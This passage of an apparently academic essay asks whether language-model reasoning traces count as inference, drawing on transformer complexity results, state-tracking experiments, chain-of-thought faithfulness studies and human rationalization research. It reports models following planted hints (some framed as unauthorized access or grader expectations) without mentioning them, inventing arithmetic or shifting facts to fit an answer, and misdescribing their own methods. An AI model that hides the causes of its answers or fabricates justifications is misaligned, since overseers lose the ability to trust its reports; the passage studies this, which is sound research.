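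Without written steps, such a network can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority, which checks whether more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate may have any number of inputs, but the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

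Tracking five cups belongs to NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the number of layers grows with log n. It is also among the hardest problems in NC¹, meaning that a fixed-depth circuit for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through arbitrarily long lists in a single pass, however it is trained.

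Merrill and Sabharwal show how this changes with the number of written steps.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What the network can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, the class that a computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once, including the cups |
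| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |

The limits in this table apply to any weights. The proofs of the abilities in the last two rows also assume that each attention head averages equally over the positions it selects and that the network rescales its vectors in a slightly unusual way. These proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that training might not find them. Their construction for a problem like the cups looks up the previous arrangement and the next swap, then writes the new arrangement, as in the trace above.

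*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes, more realistically, that networks use a fixed number of bits and round after every operation, as real computers do. Without written steps, these networks can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits can't determine whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s. So the limit on these networks doesn't depend on a conjecture, and it applies even with only two cups. Given a long enough list that mixes "swap" with "leave", such a network can't always determine in one pass which cup ends up on the left.

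With T written steps, Li and colleagues' networks can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Each written token records the value of one gate, and later passes look it up. If T can grow as fast as any fixed power of the input length, the networks can solve every problem in P/poly, a class that contains all of P and more. However, this result allows a different network for each input length, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all lengths.

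A trace of only about log n tokens adds little, because the number of possible traces is at most a power of n, which is small enough for a shallow circuit to try them all at once.

Li and colleagues also trained small networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, the networks were mostly right about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing one number out of five. Some of these networks were also trained to predict the intermediate arrangements but could not write them down before answering. Only the networks that wrote them down did well, so the extra information in training can't explain the difference.

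### Problems that more layers would solve

People can share the work in the cup problem, although Li and colleagues call it "inherently serial". One person finds the combined effect of the first two swaps, which turns A B C D E into C E A D B, while another finds that the last two exchange the first cup with the second and the third with the fourth. Applying those exchanges to C E A D B gives E C D A B. With enough people, ten rounds of combining effects in pairs can handle 1,000 swaps.

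A transformer can do something similar if it has more layers for longer lists. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a number of layers that grows with log n is enough for this kind of tracking, so the network needs only a fixed number of extra layers each time the list doubles in length.

Evaluating an arbitrary circuit seems to be different. Suppose gate 3 is NOT of input 1, gate 4 is AND of input 2 and gate 3, and so on for thousands of gates. To work on the second half in advance, you would have to allow for every combination of values the first half might pass to it, and 100 values would have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Half a list of swaps, by contrast, amounts to one rearrangement of five cups. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would yield one for every problem in P, and most complexity theorists doubt that such a method exists. If they are right, a modest number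 of extra layers won't remove the need for a long series of steps.

### What models solve without a trace

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on the 60 arrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. A two-layer network tracked about 8 moves in a single pass, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. Each network tracked more moves than it had layers, presumably because one layer can combine several moves.

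General-purpose models do far worse. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, asked open models with up to 14 billion parameters to track the arrangement of four lettered boxes through a series of swaps. When the models had to answer immediately, the best, Qwen3-14B, was right 58% of the time after two swaps. With four or more swaps, every capable model was right about one time in 24, which is chance. When Qwen3-14B wrote the arrangement after each swap, it was right 99.7% of the time after 24 swaps.

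The conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ can't explain this failure, because it concerns arbitrarily long lists and this one has only four swaps. It also doesn't apply to four boxes. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), a fixed number of layers is enough when the possible rearrangements form a solvable group, which is true for four objects but not for five. Since eight layers can learn to track 110 moves of a harder kind, Qwen3-14B has more than enough layers for four swaps, but it hasn't learned to do them in one pass.

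He and colleagues' claim that all their results match their theorems exactly is too strong, for a similar reason. When they described the moves in words, as rotations of an object, Qwen3 models that wrote no reasoning trace were right at most 3% of the time, even with only four rotations. But the models did equally badly on a version that only required adding numbers and wrapping round at 60, which a single pass can do in principle.

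Nobody knows how many ordinary problems a model could solve in a single pass. He and colleagues tested four open reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by replacing their traces with filler and making them answer. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, a drop of 52 to 60 percentage points. The largest model kept the most accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. Some of the problems the models could no longer solve may be impossible in any single pass, but the models may just not have learned to solve others that way.

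Commercial models can also do a fair amount without written reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% with filler before the answer. Redwood also tested models on questions that link two facts, such as the birth year of the director of a given film. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of them and the older Claude Opus 4 answered 31%. Claude Opus 4 answered 7% of questions that link three facts. The Gemini result is less certain because users can't turn off that model's reasoning, and the workaround for this could have raised or lowered its score.

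A model may not need a written trace to answer a question that takes a person several steps. The clearest examples of problems that do need one involve a long series of changes, each acting on the result of the last, such as finding where an item is after hundreds of moves around a warehouse. Larger models may not overcome this limit soon. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that the amount of unwritten serial computation open models can do has grown slowly in recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers.

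Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee a right answer, because one mistake can make every later step wrong. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, ten models reasoned about documents with 1,000 room swaps. Three solved all five documents, but five solved at most one. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of frontier reasoning models fell to chance on the harder tracking problems once the inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

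### The argument from necessity

When a model does track the cups correctly, there is a good argument that it infers the final arrangement:

1. The model can't find the final arrangement without writing the earlier ones.
2. It gets each arrangement from the one before and the next swap.
3. The final arrangement is right, including for lists that nobody has written before.
4. Therefore, the model infers the final arrangement from what it has written.

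The experiments with boxes support all three premises. When Xin replaced one arrangement in a trace with a wrong one, Qwen3-14B carried on from the wrong one at least 97% of the time. The model also can't have memorized the answers, because there are ten ways to swap two of five cups and therefore 10²⁴ different lists of 24 swaps.

These premises rule out several other explanations. The model had no earlier answer to report, so it isn't like the teacher who reports an earlier inference. The answer isn't overdetermined, because the model has no other way to get it. Dots don't help with long lists, because they add no layers. He and colleagues prove more generally that a model whose trace has been replaced by anything unrelated to the trace's content can do no better than a fixed number of passes allows.

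The trace also looks like what Broome calls reasoning. Each line states where the cups are, and the model gets the next line from it by following a rule. Each line is therefore a key part of the input to the next, as it is when a person works on a scratchpad. Millière and Buckner doubt that traces generally work this way.

### A calculator's register

To compute 340 + 68 + 25, a pocket calculator that adds two numbers at a time has to store 408 in a register, a small memory that holds one number, before it can add 25. It can't reach 433 without an intermediate result, it computes each total from the one before, and it gives correct answers to sums that nobody has typed before. All three premises are true of the calculator, but nobody thinks it infers 433, so the argument needs another premise.

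A line in a trace has more uses than a number in a calculator's register. A language model can use the line to answer questions, such as which cup was third after the second swap or why B moved, while a calculator can only use 408 in the next sum. But this difference would remain even if the model could find the answer without writing anything, so a defender who relies on it has replaced the argument from necessity with a different one.

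The objection shows only that one can store a needed result with or without inferring. A person who tracks the cups on paper also stores results on the page, and she is inferring, so the objection doesn't show that the model isn't.

Xin's edits show one way the models resemble the calculator. If someone changed the number in its register, the calculator would carry on from the wrong total. The models mostly did the same, and none returned to the correct arrangement in more than 6% of cases. A person might have looked back and noticed that the line didn't follow from the one above. But the examples these models were given to imitate contained no corrections, and the reasoning models among them had their usual thinking switched off.

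### The same work without text

A network also doesn't have to write its intermediate results as text. Researchers have built networks that run a block of layers repeatedly, and others that feed the final vector back in as the next input in place of a token. A fixed number of such loops has the same limit as a single pass, as He and colleagues point out. If the number of loops can grow with the length of the list, the loops can replace the written steps. Such a network could track the cups through 1,000 swaps and write only the last arrangement.

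Some models fall between single-pass computation and written reasoning. DiffusionGemma, for example, produces a stretch of text by revising it over many passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the limit on its unwritten serial computation at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't read the information passed between revisions, but only 1.1 times if they can.

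The vectors in a looping network could hold the same arrangements as the written trace. Each arrangement would be just as necessary, and the network would derive it from the previous one. If being necessary makes the written steps inferences, then the steps in the loop are inferences too. But those steps happen inside the network, so they seem as subpersonal as a single forward pass.

Extra layers cause a similar problem. If a developer added enough layers for a model to track 20 swaps in one pass, the model would no longer need to write the arrangements for a list of that length, but it might still write them and use each one to get the next. It would be odd if those lines stopped being inferences because the model had gained layers it didn't use.

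People, too, can carry out the steps a task requires without inferring. Someone watching a street performer shuffle cups can keep her eyes on the one that hides the ball. Her visual system has to work out the ball's position after every move from its previous one, but she follows the ball by sight and doesn't draw a conclusion from premises. If a friend instead described the moves over the phone and she wrote down each arrangement, she would be inferring. Both tasks require intermediate results, but on the phone she accepts each arrangement as true, and if her friend said that one of the swaps never happened, she would know which lines to cross out.

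## Unstated causes in model traces and in human explanations

A model's answer can depend on both its written steps and something those steps leave out. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question, see whether the model's answer changes to the hinted option, and then check whether the trace mentions the hint. People also leave out causes when they explain their choices, and psychologists have studied this for decades. If people can reason despite these omissions, perhaps models can too.

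### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the right one was always in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' traces contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern.

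In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary of their work, describes the six kinds of hint they gave the models, all pointing to wrong answers. Some were friendly, such as a user's own guess, while others were presented as coming from unauthorized access to the system. When the models appeared to rely on a hint, 25% of Claude's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it.

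In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on twelve open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. Young counted an answer as influenced if it changed to the hinted one, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the trace relied on the hint. By this measure, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of influenced answers and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. Model size explained little of the difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

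In a second method, Young searched each trace for telltale words and sent the unclear cases to three other models. The two methods gave quite different results for some hints.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
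| Metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method counted any trace with a phrase like "the professor believes", so the models probably mentioned the professor in most of these traces. But Claude judged that they relied on the professor's opinion in only about half.

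The lowest figure, 35.5%, may be too low for another reason. Young's sixth hint moved the target answer to first place without adding any text, and only 186 answers changed to match it. Some of those changes may have been unrelated to the hint, since a slight difference in the prompt can be enough to change a model's answer. If chance produced as many as 186 of the 650 changes in the first row, the model had no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be about 50%.

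DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time in Young's study, compared with 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment, so none of these percentages is a fixed property of a model.

A keyword search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress mentions of the hints, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short answer has to leave out most of the trace.

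### What a missing hint shows about the steps

A professor's opinion is a decent reason for choosing an answer, so a model that follows it without mentioning it has left out one of its better premises. If a model instead chooses an option because of its position on the page, the unstated cause is a bias. Mentioning it couldn't have defended the answer, because an option's position is unrelated to what the option says.

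In either case, the written steps may still have produced the answer. The hint could have worked in two ways:

> hint → trace → answer
>
> hint → answer

On the first path, the hint leads the model to write steps that favour B, and the model then gets B from those steps. Similarly, someone who badly wants a house is still reasoning, though in a biased way, when she notices only its good points and concludes from them that it is worth the price. On the second path, the model is like Lehrer's lawyer, who has an argument for his belief but holds it because of the tarot cards.

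An experimenter could tell the paths apart by moving the trace to a copy of the question without the hint. If the model still answered B, the steps would be enough to produce that answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case that seems to follow the second path. A prompt suggested that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4, and the model wrote a derivation with invented arithmetic that ended in 4. An analysis of the network showed that the answer came mainly from the hint and that the steps had little effect.

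### A question and its reverse

Models also leave out causes that nobody planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The right answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

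One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere, and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrote that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense, and also answered no. It answered no to the first question in 99% of 200 runs and to the second in 63%. In other pairs, models changed the facts between questions, for example by giving the same film two release dates.

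Arcuschin and colleagues counted a question and its reverse as an unfaithful pair if the model did at least 50 percentage points better on one than on the other, and if its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that kind. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only two such pairs with a small thinking budget. With a much larger budget it had slightly more, because it answered some questions it had previously declined and invented reasons for its answers.

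Even with these low rates, the remaining traces may be inaccurate. A model that settled on the right answer to both questions and then made up an argument for each would pass this test. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this and treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

They also admit that they haven't established what causes what. Rewording a question might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then lead it to a different answer. In that case, the written steps would help produce the answer. However, they found that they could partly detect the model's lean towards yes or no inside the network before it wrote anything. But an early lean could also affect which facts the model recalls, so this finding fits both explanations.

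Arcuschin and colleagues found something closer to a failure of inference when models worked on difficult mathematics problems. Models sometimes reached the right conclusion through an illogical step, then classified that step as illogical when asked about it in a separate run. This resembles Hlobil's example of a person who draws a conclusion and denies that the premises support it. However, the models did not do both in the same text.

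### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. According to Barez and colleagues, the network added 36 and 59 partly by looking up something like "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" and partly by calculating. But when researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

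The model gave that false description after the sum, in reply to a new question. The description therefore isn't a trace of the sum, and it can't show whether a model that does write out the carrying steps gets its answer from them. A person who knows that 9 × 6 is 54 can't say how her brain retrieved the number either. The model seems to have described itself using a general account of how people add, and psychologists have long suspected that people explain themselves in much the same way.

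### Stockings and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

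In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs, including "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. "Ocean-moon" was meant to make them think of Tide. Across eight cues of this kind, memorizing the pairs raised the rate at which students gave the intended word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

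People also reported influences that hadn't affected them. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but 55% of these students said it had lowered at least one.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They argued that people explain their behaviour with general theories about what usually causes it, and are right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible. In one of their best studies, some students read an extract from a novel with a passage removed. When they later saw the passage, they predicted that it would have made the extract more moving. Students who had read the full extract reported about the same effect, although the passage had made no difference. These students seem to have guessed how the passage affected them, as an outsider would.

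Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the statistical tests in this line of research were unsuitable. They reanalysed one of Nisbett's related studies and found clear signs that people did have access to these processes. They thought researchers should ask when people have such access. The design of the stockings study adds to this worry, because each shopper saw one arrangement and made one choice, while the effect of position appears only when someone compares many shoppers' choices.

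Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may have mattered only indirectly. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and keeps switching to the latest pair as long as it seems no worse. She will end up with the pair on the right, but she chose it by comparing the stockings, so she is correct to deny that she chose it for its position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that critics of introspection expect it to reveal what caused a mental process, when its target is the process itself.

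### Reasons for a choice that someone didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson could show only that a group had misjudged the causes of its choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect such errors in individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen, then asked them to explain their choice.

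Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Some then gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected, such as its dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph in front of them looked solemn. So at least some people still had their actual reasons in mind. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out people noticing the swap but being afraid to mention it.

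People explained the swapped choices with as much confidence and detail as the real ones, so a listener can't tell the two kinds of explanation apart by their tone. That doesn't establish the radical reading Johansson and colleagues mention, on which people normally make up their reasons and the truthful report is what needs defending. A witness who misremembers a face may sound as sure as one who remembers it correctly, and that doesn't make most testimony false.

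Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, adding a trained interviewer who helped people describe how they had made some of their choices. With this help, people noticed most of the swaps. People may therefore be able to learn more about how they choose than they usually do, though describing a choice carefully could instead have simply helped them remember the face.

The effect occurs with choices that people can defend on the facts, as well as with matters of taste such as attractiveness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two answers written by an AI system and sometimes presented the rejected answer as their choice. The participants did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star, but after the swap praised the other answer as "specific and accurate",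 although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

### Split brains and moral verdicts

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then pointed to a picture of a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga calls the system that produces such explanations the interpreter.

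The case shows that a person can fluently explain an action without access to its cause. It doesn't show how often other people do this, since the surgery had cut off the information that the speaking half of his brain needed.

Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told students about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception, and suffer no harm. Many students called this wrong and stuck to their verdict even after the interviewer rejected every reason they gave. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He thinks moral judgments are mostly quick and automatic, and that people reason mainly to justify them afterwards. But Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many participants didn't believe the act would be harmless, so they still had a reason for their verdict, though the interviewer had told them it didn't count.

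### Choice blindness in models

Wu also tried to mislead fifteen language models about their own choices. Each model compared two responses and chose one as better. The experimenter then replied as though the model had preferred the other one and asked why. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 chose response B, explaining that B tried to move the discussion towards a solution and that A was unhelpful. When told that it had preferred A, it described A as focused and clear and B as a confusing tangent.

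The models seldom accepted the false report. Nine of the fifteen did so at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. When the first reply contained only the choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still caught nearly every false report.

Wu takes this to show that models catch the false report by matching text, not by monitoring themselves. However, the model's first reply was still in its context, whereas the human participants had to rely on memory. People who had written down their choice would check their notes too. Models may also have accepted the false report out of politeness, since most of them gave up their real preferences when the experimenter openly pressed them.

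The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) is a closer equivalent of the card trick because it changes the record itself, replacing a word throughout the model's own reply before the model continues. It scores separately whether the model remarks on the odd word and whether it realizes that someone substituted it. For example, a model that apologized for a typing error would have remarked on the word without realizing that someone else had put it there.

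*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a case in which models reported an earlier choice they hadn't made. Researchers asked models to choose one of ten options secretly and reveal it later. The text and the model's state were identical in every run until the reveal, but the answers were spread across all ten options, so the model hadn't settled on one beforehand. When the researchers wrote a particular choice into the model's context and labelled it secret, the model gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability, which shows that it could keep a secret choice even though the instruction to choose hadn't been enough to make it choose one.

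### How the human and model accounts compare

People in these studies explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its trace before it answers.

| Case | When the account comes | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stockings | After the choice | It leaves out position and cites quality |
| Swapped faces | After the choice | Some reasons fit only the rejected face |
| Planted hints | Before the answer | It often leaves out the hint |
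| Reversed questions | Before the answer | The facts or standards change to suit the answer |
| 36 + 59 | After the answer | It describes a different method |

The order matters because a reason someone gives after choosing can't have helped cause the choice unless she already had it in mind. A trace comes before the answer, so it can affect the answer unless the answer was already determined, a possibility Lanham and colleagues warn about.

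Settling on an answer early and leaving out a cause are different faults, and they may not occur together. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that traces tended not to change the answer when the model already had a strong belief about it, but were more often unfaithful when its belief was weak. Similarly, Wu's models accepted false reports more readily when their preferences were weak.

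People and models also have access to different information. A shopper remembers looking at the stockings, though perhaps not what made her prefer one pair. A model can draw on everything written so far and on the cached results of its earlier passes, but these may not describe how those passes worked. It also could never find the random draw of a token by looking inward, so if it picked option 7 this way, it can truthfully say little more about the choice than that 7 was drawn.

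A false explanation can affect what a person does next. Wu cites studies in which people came to prefer faces they had been tricked into defending, and in which reversing people's answers to a political survey changed how they intended to vote. Models behave similarly within one conversation. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, once a model had named an option, its later preference matched that option about 99% of the time, and its explanations followed that option too. According to *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model also tends to keep an earlier answer that is visible to it, but only when the answer is presented as its own rather than another model's.

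Without some form of stored memory, a model can't use what it wrote in one conversation when it answers in another. The reversed questions are therefore a harsher test than they seem, because Gemini didn't have access to its argument about hemispheres when it answered the second question. Asking both questions in the same conversation would be a fairer test of whether it stands by its reasons. If it rejected its own argument with that argument still in the conversation, the change would need explaining, as it would if a person rejected her own argument a minute after giving it.

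### From a shared failing to a shared ability

Someone might conclude from these parallels that models reason as we do, since people rationalize too. The argument would run as follows:

1. People often give reasons that didn't produce their choices.
2. People nevertheless make inferences.
3. Models often give reasons that didn't produce their answers.
4. Therefore, models make inferences.

People and models both sometimes leave out the causes of their answers when they explain them, but this doesn't show that models make inferences as people do. Different processes can produce the same error, as when a satnav and a local guide working from memory both direct a driver down a closed road. The shared failing is also weak evidence because models learned to explain things from text written by people, including their rationalizations. We would therefore expect models to copy the habit whether or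 not they infer anything.

The parallel with human explanations does answer the argument that models don't infer because their traces leave out causes. People's explanations leave out causes too, so by that standard people wouldn't infer either. This removes an objection but gives no positive reason to think that models infer.

Even if that standard applies to both people and models, the human studies don't show that people rarely infer, because most of the tasks didn't call for inference. Participants choosing the best of four identical pairs of stockings, or naming a detergent, had nothing from which to infer an answer. Nisbett and Wilson also say that they chose situations in which they expected people's reports to be wrong, though they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect.

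One experiment in their review comes closer. The psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one cord moving, and they soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third said the moving cord had helped. If Maier had first shown them a useless hint, they credited that instead. They were wrong about where the idea had come from, but a person can make that mistake and still correctly work out that a weighted cord will swing within reach, and why.

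The best evidence that people infer comes from how they respond to changes and corrections, not from how they explain their choices. If you change a figure in a column that someone is adding up, her total changes to match, and if you show her a mistake, she corrects it. Experiments that edit a model's written steps test for the first of these responses, and a model could show it even if its trace never mentioned a professor who had influenced it.

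### When rationalizing is useful

The psychologist Fiery Cushman defended rationalization in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020). He thinks that giving reasons can help the person who gives them, in addition to persuading others, the purpose described in other accounts. People often act out of habit, instinct or conformity to a social norm, without reasoning about what to do. Afterwards, they ask which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and adopt them. Habits and norms often develop because they work, so rationalization can turn the information in them into beliefs and desires that a person can reason with.

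Suppose a woman always avoids one street on her way home. When a friend asks why, she decides it must be because the traffic there is bad. She may never have had that thought before, in which case it wasn't her reason. But if she picked up the habit through years of delays, the belief is probably true. She has inferred it from her own behaviour, and she can then use it as a premise in another inference, such as when she plans a visitor's route the next day.

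This benefit depends on the original behaviour reflecting something true. The hints in these experiments pointed to wrong answers, so a model that invented a derivation to fit one would gain only false premises. Gemini's tendency to answer no carried no information about where the salt flat was. But a model may lean towards an answer because of something it learned in training and hasn't written down. If it then looked for a reason and found a true one, it could use that reason in later steps, even though the reason hadn't caused it to lean towards the answer.

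## Reasons produced to justify and persuade

Cushman thinks rationalizing benefits the person who does it, because it gives her beliefs she can reason with. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people give reasons mainly to influence what others believe and how others see them. If Mercier and Sperber are right, it is normal for people to come up with reasons after making up their minds, and a model that writes a trace to justify its answer may not be so different from a person.

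### An ability to find and judge reasons

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber use "inference" much more broadly than Boghossian does. They apply it to any process that produces new representations from earlier ones, including the unconscious processes behind vision and movement. They treat reasoning as a special case, in which a person is aware of both a conclusion and reasons to accept it.

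Mercier and Sperber think reasoning also rests on intuition. Most people who hear Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" see at once that thinking is a good enough reason to accept that you exist, but find it much harder to say why. Mercier and Sperber propose that a mental mechanism produces these intuitions about what supports what. We aren't aware of how it works, but they hold that we are acting "at a personal level" when we accept a conclusion because an argument for it seems strong, or when we build a longer argument from steps that each seem strong enough.

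This is close to Boghossian's taking condition, with the taking understood as an intuition of support. Hlobil's objection to treating the taking as an intuition therefore applies.

### Convincing others and defending oneself

Mercier and Sperber think the main function of reasoning is argument, where a trait's function is the effect that explains why it evolved and persisted. On the traditional view, the function of reasoning is to correct our intuitions and improve our decisions. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. She may not trust Martin enough to change her plan if he just tells her to take line B, but she probably will if he adds that line A wasn't working this morning. He then gets his message across, and she gains information she would otherwise have rejected.

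In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber add justification as a second function. They explain in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (2019) that people choose whom to cooperate with partly by reputation, so people benefit from being able to defend what they have done. In *Replies to Critics* (2019), they say that the reasons people produce generally play no causal role in how they reach their answers.

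The theory predicts that people will mostly look for reasons that support their own side and settle for the first decent one. Suppose Martin wants to rent a flat in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. Sarah could reply that it would lengthen hers, that she has had the longer commute for years, or that she would have to travel at rush hour. It is easier for Martin to wait for her objection than to prepare for them all. The theory also predicts that people will be more demanding when they judge someone else's reasons, but still willing to accept a good argument for a conclusion they dislike, since otherwise they would gain nothing from listening.

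Some of the evidence comes from groups discussing the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 10% of people get it right on their own, but in one set of experiments groups reached 80%. Paying people for right answers doesn't produce this improvement. According to Mercier and Sperber, transcripts show that most group members changed their minds only when an argument convinced them.

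### Rejecting one's own argument

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, adapted the swapped-photograph trick to compare how people treat an argument when they produce it and when they evaluate it. In the first experiment, 237 people solved five short logic problems and explained each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and could change their own answers.

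For one problem, the researchers showed participants their own answer and explanation but attributed them to another participant. They also told participants that they had originally given a different answer, which was the correct one if they had been wrong and a common mistake if they had been right. A second experiment with 174 people repeated the trick. The table covers the people who didn't notice it.

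| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |

In the second experiment, people also gave a quick answer before writing an argument for it, and could change the answer as they wrote. We can measure how well they told bad answers from good ones by

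D = share of wrong answers rejected − share of right answers rejected

As authors, they abandoned 20% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones, so D was −4 percentage points. D was 26 points when they judged an argument they believed was someone else's.

The overall rejection rates are weaker evidence than they look, because an author who rejected her argument had to change her answer, while a judge who rejected it only had to keep the answer she thought was hers. Someone who never changed her answer would accept every argument as an author and reject every one as a judge. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* describes a similar experiment in which people estimated life expectancy in various countries. The researchers later attributed an arbitrary estimate to them and presented their real one as advice. People gave more weight to the arbitrary estimate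 than to their real one.

Loyalty to an answer people think is their own can't explain the rise in D, because it would make them equally likely to keep right and wrong answers. But the judges who had been wrong were also shown the right answer and told it was theirs, and some may have seen that it was better without examining the argument. Being shown the right answer might have been enough to help them, even though the second experiment shows that seeing the problem again was not.

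Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* also suggests that some of the participants whose results were counted may not have been paying much attention. The researchers excluded the half or so who said they had noticed the trick, and those people had tended to do better on the problems. However, only about a third of those who claimed to have noticed could identify the altered problem, so the exclusions probably removed some people who had been fooled. Inattention alone also wouldn't make people better at telling good answers from bad.

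### Critics and replies

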